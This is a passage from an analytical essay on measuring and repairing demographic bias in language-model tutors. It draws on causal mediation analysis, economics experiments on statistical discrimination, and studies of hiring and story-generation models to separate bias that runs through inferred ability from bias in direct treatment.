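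Researchers often skip these steps and compare decisions with real outcomes. If employers pay two equally productive groups differently, the researchers conclude that the employers are prejudiced. This conclusion holds only if the employers know how productive the groups are. Bohren and colleagues reviewed 105 economics papers that tested for discrimination between 1990 and 2018, and found that only seven tested whether beliefs were wrong.

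Their own experiment shows how much this can matter. They had 589 people in the United States and India answer 50 maths questions. Another 577 people acted as employers, each of whom saw 20 profiles and stated the highest wage they would pay each worker. The profiles gave the worker's nationality, gender and age, along with details such as a favourite film. An employer earned one cent for each correct answer by a hired worker, so wages and scores are on the same scale:

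| Comparison | Gap in wage offers (cents) | Gap in correct answers | Gap employers expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Americans minus Indians | −2.14 | +0.65 | −2.72 |
| Men minus women | +1.05 | +3.32 | +1.89 |

Employers offered Americans 2.14 cents less than Indians, although Americans did slightly better (the difference was not statistically significant). The employers expected Americans to get 2.72 fewer answers right. Given that belief, they offered Americans 0.58 cents more than the expected scores would justify, so any prejudice was slightly against Indians. Someone who assumed that employers knew the actual scores would instead infer a prejudice against Americans worth 2.79 cents.

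Bohren and colleagues asked employers about these beliefs after the wage offers, so some employers may have adjusted their beliefs to justify their offers. Paying half of the employers for accuracy made almost no difference to the answers, which is somewhat reassuring.

An auditor of language models would make the same mistake by using students' real exam results as the mediator instead of the model's ratings. Suppose the two groups in the worked example really differ by 0.5 points of ability, but the model rates them 1.5 points apart. With the real difference, the explained component is 1.0 × 0.5 = 0.5 grades, and the other 1.5 grades look like direct treatment. With the model's ratings, the explained component is 1.5 grades and only 0.5 is left. The second calculation divides the gap correctly between the two routes, even though the ratings overstate the difference in ability.

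### Whether the inference is accurate

The decomposition addresses whether the model infers ability from the group. It does not test whether that inference is accurate for the students concerned, or whether acting on it helps them. A model could judge the group's average ability correctly and still harm students by simplifying. It could also misjudge the average and happen to write a text that suits them.

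There is little evidence on whether models' beliefs about groups are accurate. Wang and colleagues leave the question open for the hiring models. *Actions Speak Louder than Words* (2025) found that several biases in simulated decisions by models such as GPT-4o point in the same direction as real differences in behaviour between groups. The size of the simulated differences may still be badly wrong. In *Free-form Association Tasks Reveal Stereotype Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-4o mini predicted how members of various social groups would interpret things. A classifier could identify the group from these predictions with over 90 percent accuracy in several domains, far more easily than from people's own answers. Neither result concerns students' ability, but a model that exaggerates other group differences may well exaggerate differences in ability too.

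A tutor model's estimate of ability could also be accurate for rural Indians in general but wrong for those who use the model. A rural student who asks about a capacitor in an entrance examination problem has probably studied more physics than most rural students. Bohren and colleagues describe an employer who makes this kind of error, knowing a group's average productivity but not realising that its more productive members are the ones who apply.

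Even a correct group average is weak evidence about one student's ability. Suppose true ability is normally distributed in two groups, with a mean of 7 in one, 5.5 in the other, and a standard deviation of 1.5 in both. A randomly chosen student from the lower-scoring group will then be more able than a randomly chosen student from the higher-scoring group about 24 percent of the time.

Arrow's theory gives another reason not to treat accuracy as a defence. If students who get simpler explanations learn less physics, the model's low estimate of their ability becomes more accurate because the model acted on it. Onuchic points out that statistical discrimination is inefficient in Arrow's version, although some readers take it to be unfortunate but efficient.

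### Comparing a model's assumptions with the real world

Plečko (2026), in *Causal Bias Detection in Generative Artificial Intelligence*, offers a way to measure how far a model's assumptions depart from reality along each causal route. An ordinary prediction program takes people's education and income from real records and predicts only the outcome. A language model can also generate the education and income, so it has its own version of every link in the causal diagram. Plečko replaces the real links with the model's, one at a time, and recalculates the effects.

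Let x be the group, z background characteristics such as age, w the mediators and y the outcome. The probability of the outcome is then the sum, over all values of z and w, of

Pᵃ(y | x, z, w) × Pᵇ(w | x′, z) × Pᶜ(z | x″)

The letters a, b and c show whether each link comes from real data or from the model. The three values of x can differ, as in the natural effects described earlier. Changing only x gives the direct effect, and changing only x′ gives the effect through the mediators. Changing b from "real" to "model" shows how the model's beliefs about the mediators affect the result. The formula is valid only if the diagram is right, which again requires that the mediators and the outcome share no unmeasured causes.

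In one application, Plečko took people's race, sex and age from a 2023 American survey on drug use and had language models write a short story about each person, mentioning their education, income and whether they smoked marijuana every month. A second model then extracted those facts. In the survey, Black and Hispanic people were less likely to smoke marijuana monthly than White people of the same sex, age, education and income, with a direct effect of −3.8 percentage points (plus or minus 1.8). In the stories by Gemma 3 27B, they were more likely to, with a direct effect of +4.3 points (plus or minus 2.9). The effect through education and income was close to zero in both, so the model's error was in the direct link between race and marijuana use.

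In another case, the error also affected the mediators. American minorities have a higher risk of diabetes, and 2.7 percentage points of the difference come through education, income, weight and exercise. When Qwen 3.5 27B supplied every link, that effect became −6.3 points, as if these factors lowered minorities' relative risk. Across ten open-weight models and three datasets, 7 to 44 percent of the effects that disadvantage a group in reality changed sign, depending on the model, and 15 to 44 percent became larger.

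For tutoring, an auditor could collect real physics marks for students with different languages of schooling, incomes and locations. The model would write explanations once with the real marks in the prompt and once with marks it had estimated itself. In the worked example, the effect through ability would be 0.5 grades with the real marks and 1.5 with the estimated ones, so the model's exaggeration of the differences in marks accounts for 1.0 of the 1.5 grades.

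This assumes that the model uses a stated mark in the same way as its own estimate, which may not be true. It also assumes that the real marks are a fair standard. If the examination is in English, the marks may understate how much physics Hindi-medium students know, and a model that repeated the error would appear accurate.

### Whether a simpler text helps the student

A simpler explanation does not necessarily harm a student. Some students would be better off with the explanation at grade level 8 than with the one at grade level 18. In hiring, by contrast, every applicant wants the job, so it is clear who loses. Gupta and colleagues accept that simpler English may help students with limited English. They measured the texts without testing whether anyone learned from them, and they make no claim about which level is best for learning.

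For disability, identical treatment can be the wrong aim. Wang and colleagues point out that American disability law emphasises reasonable accommodation, whereas the norms for race and gender centre on equal treatment. Bhargava, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2026) also acknowledge in *Beyond Demographic Discrimination* that equal treatment is contested, because some theories of justice would favour the disadvantaged candidate when two are equally qualified.

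But a reason to adapt to a student's needs doesn't justify guessing those needs from the student's group. Bhargava and colleagues gave six models 697 pairs of equally qualified candidates and asked either who was likely to be chosen or who should be. Claude Opus 4.6 treated the candidates equally more often when deciding than when predicting, by 52 percentage points on average. GPT-5.5 did not make this distinction. A tutor could likewise predict that Hindi-medium students read English more slowly on average without assuming that the student asking does.

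The usual defence of statistical discrimination is that better information is too hard to get. An employer can't easily try out every applicant, but a tutor can ask a student to solve a short problem, or ask whether they are familiar with phase angles. After that, knowing the student's group should add little information. A low score may reflect a bad school, which is a serious objection to using the score to decide who gets a job. The objection matters less in tutoring, because a student who hasn't learned about capacitors needs the definition whatever the reason.

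Students can also recover more easily from a text that is too hard than from one that is too simple. They usually notice when a text is too hard and can ask for a simpler one, although some will give up. If the text is too simple, they may never learn that the model left out a method. This favours starting somewhat too high when the model knows only the student's group, provided that asking for help is easy.

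### Repairs for each route

The hiring results give some support to the remedy already suggested for the ability route, which is to give the model better evidence about the individual student. In the study by Wang and colleagues, instruction-trained models penalised female, Black and disabled candidates further when their profiles lacked work experience. Employers guess in a similar way. However, no one has shown that a tutor's diagnostic question closes the gap in explanations. Fuentes and Mueller's experiment with occupations comes closest, but its results were mixed.

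Correcting the model's beliefs about groups is a weaker fix. Bohren and colleagues told the employers in their experiment the groups' true average scores, then had them make ten more offers. The advantage for Indian workers fell by half, from 2.14 cents to 1.07. But the disadvantage for women grew from 1.05 cents to about 1.7 because employers had underestimated the real gap in scores, though this change was on the edge of statistical significance. In the worked example, accurate averages would similarly leave a gap of 0.5 grades through ability, and every student would still get a text based on their group.

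Addressing the direct route requires changing how the model responds to a student's group when it already has information about the student's ability. The simplest way is to instruct the model, but the evidence that this works is mixed. Bowen, Price and colleagues found racial differences in models' mortgage recommendations, and telling the models to make unbiased decisions eliminated the gap in approvals. But Veldanda's instructions did not significantly change the style of explanations. An approval is a single yes or no, which may be easier to equalise across groups than the wording of several paragraphs.

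*StereoTales* (2026) tested 23 models on 3,555 story prompts. Asking the models to focus on fairness and objectivity made almost no difference, but explicitly banning reliance on stereotypes reduced the number of harmful associations. A tutor's developer might therefore do better to forbid specific assumptions, such as that a Hindi-medium student has weak English, than to ask for fairness. The developer should also remove any instruction to match the student's background.

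Some direct effects may be worth keeping, such as describing a diagram in words for a blind student. *Causally Fair Generation with Large Language Models* (2026) proposes a method for such cases, called fair generation, which aims to remove selected sources of disparity from outputs while keeping the paths that people consider permissible. A developer could use it to block the path from caste to inferred ability and leave open the path from a stated visual impairment to longer descriptions. Someone would still have to decide which paths are permissible, and for reading level that decision depends on trials that measure what students learn.
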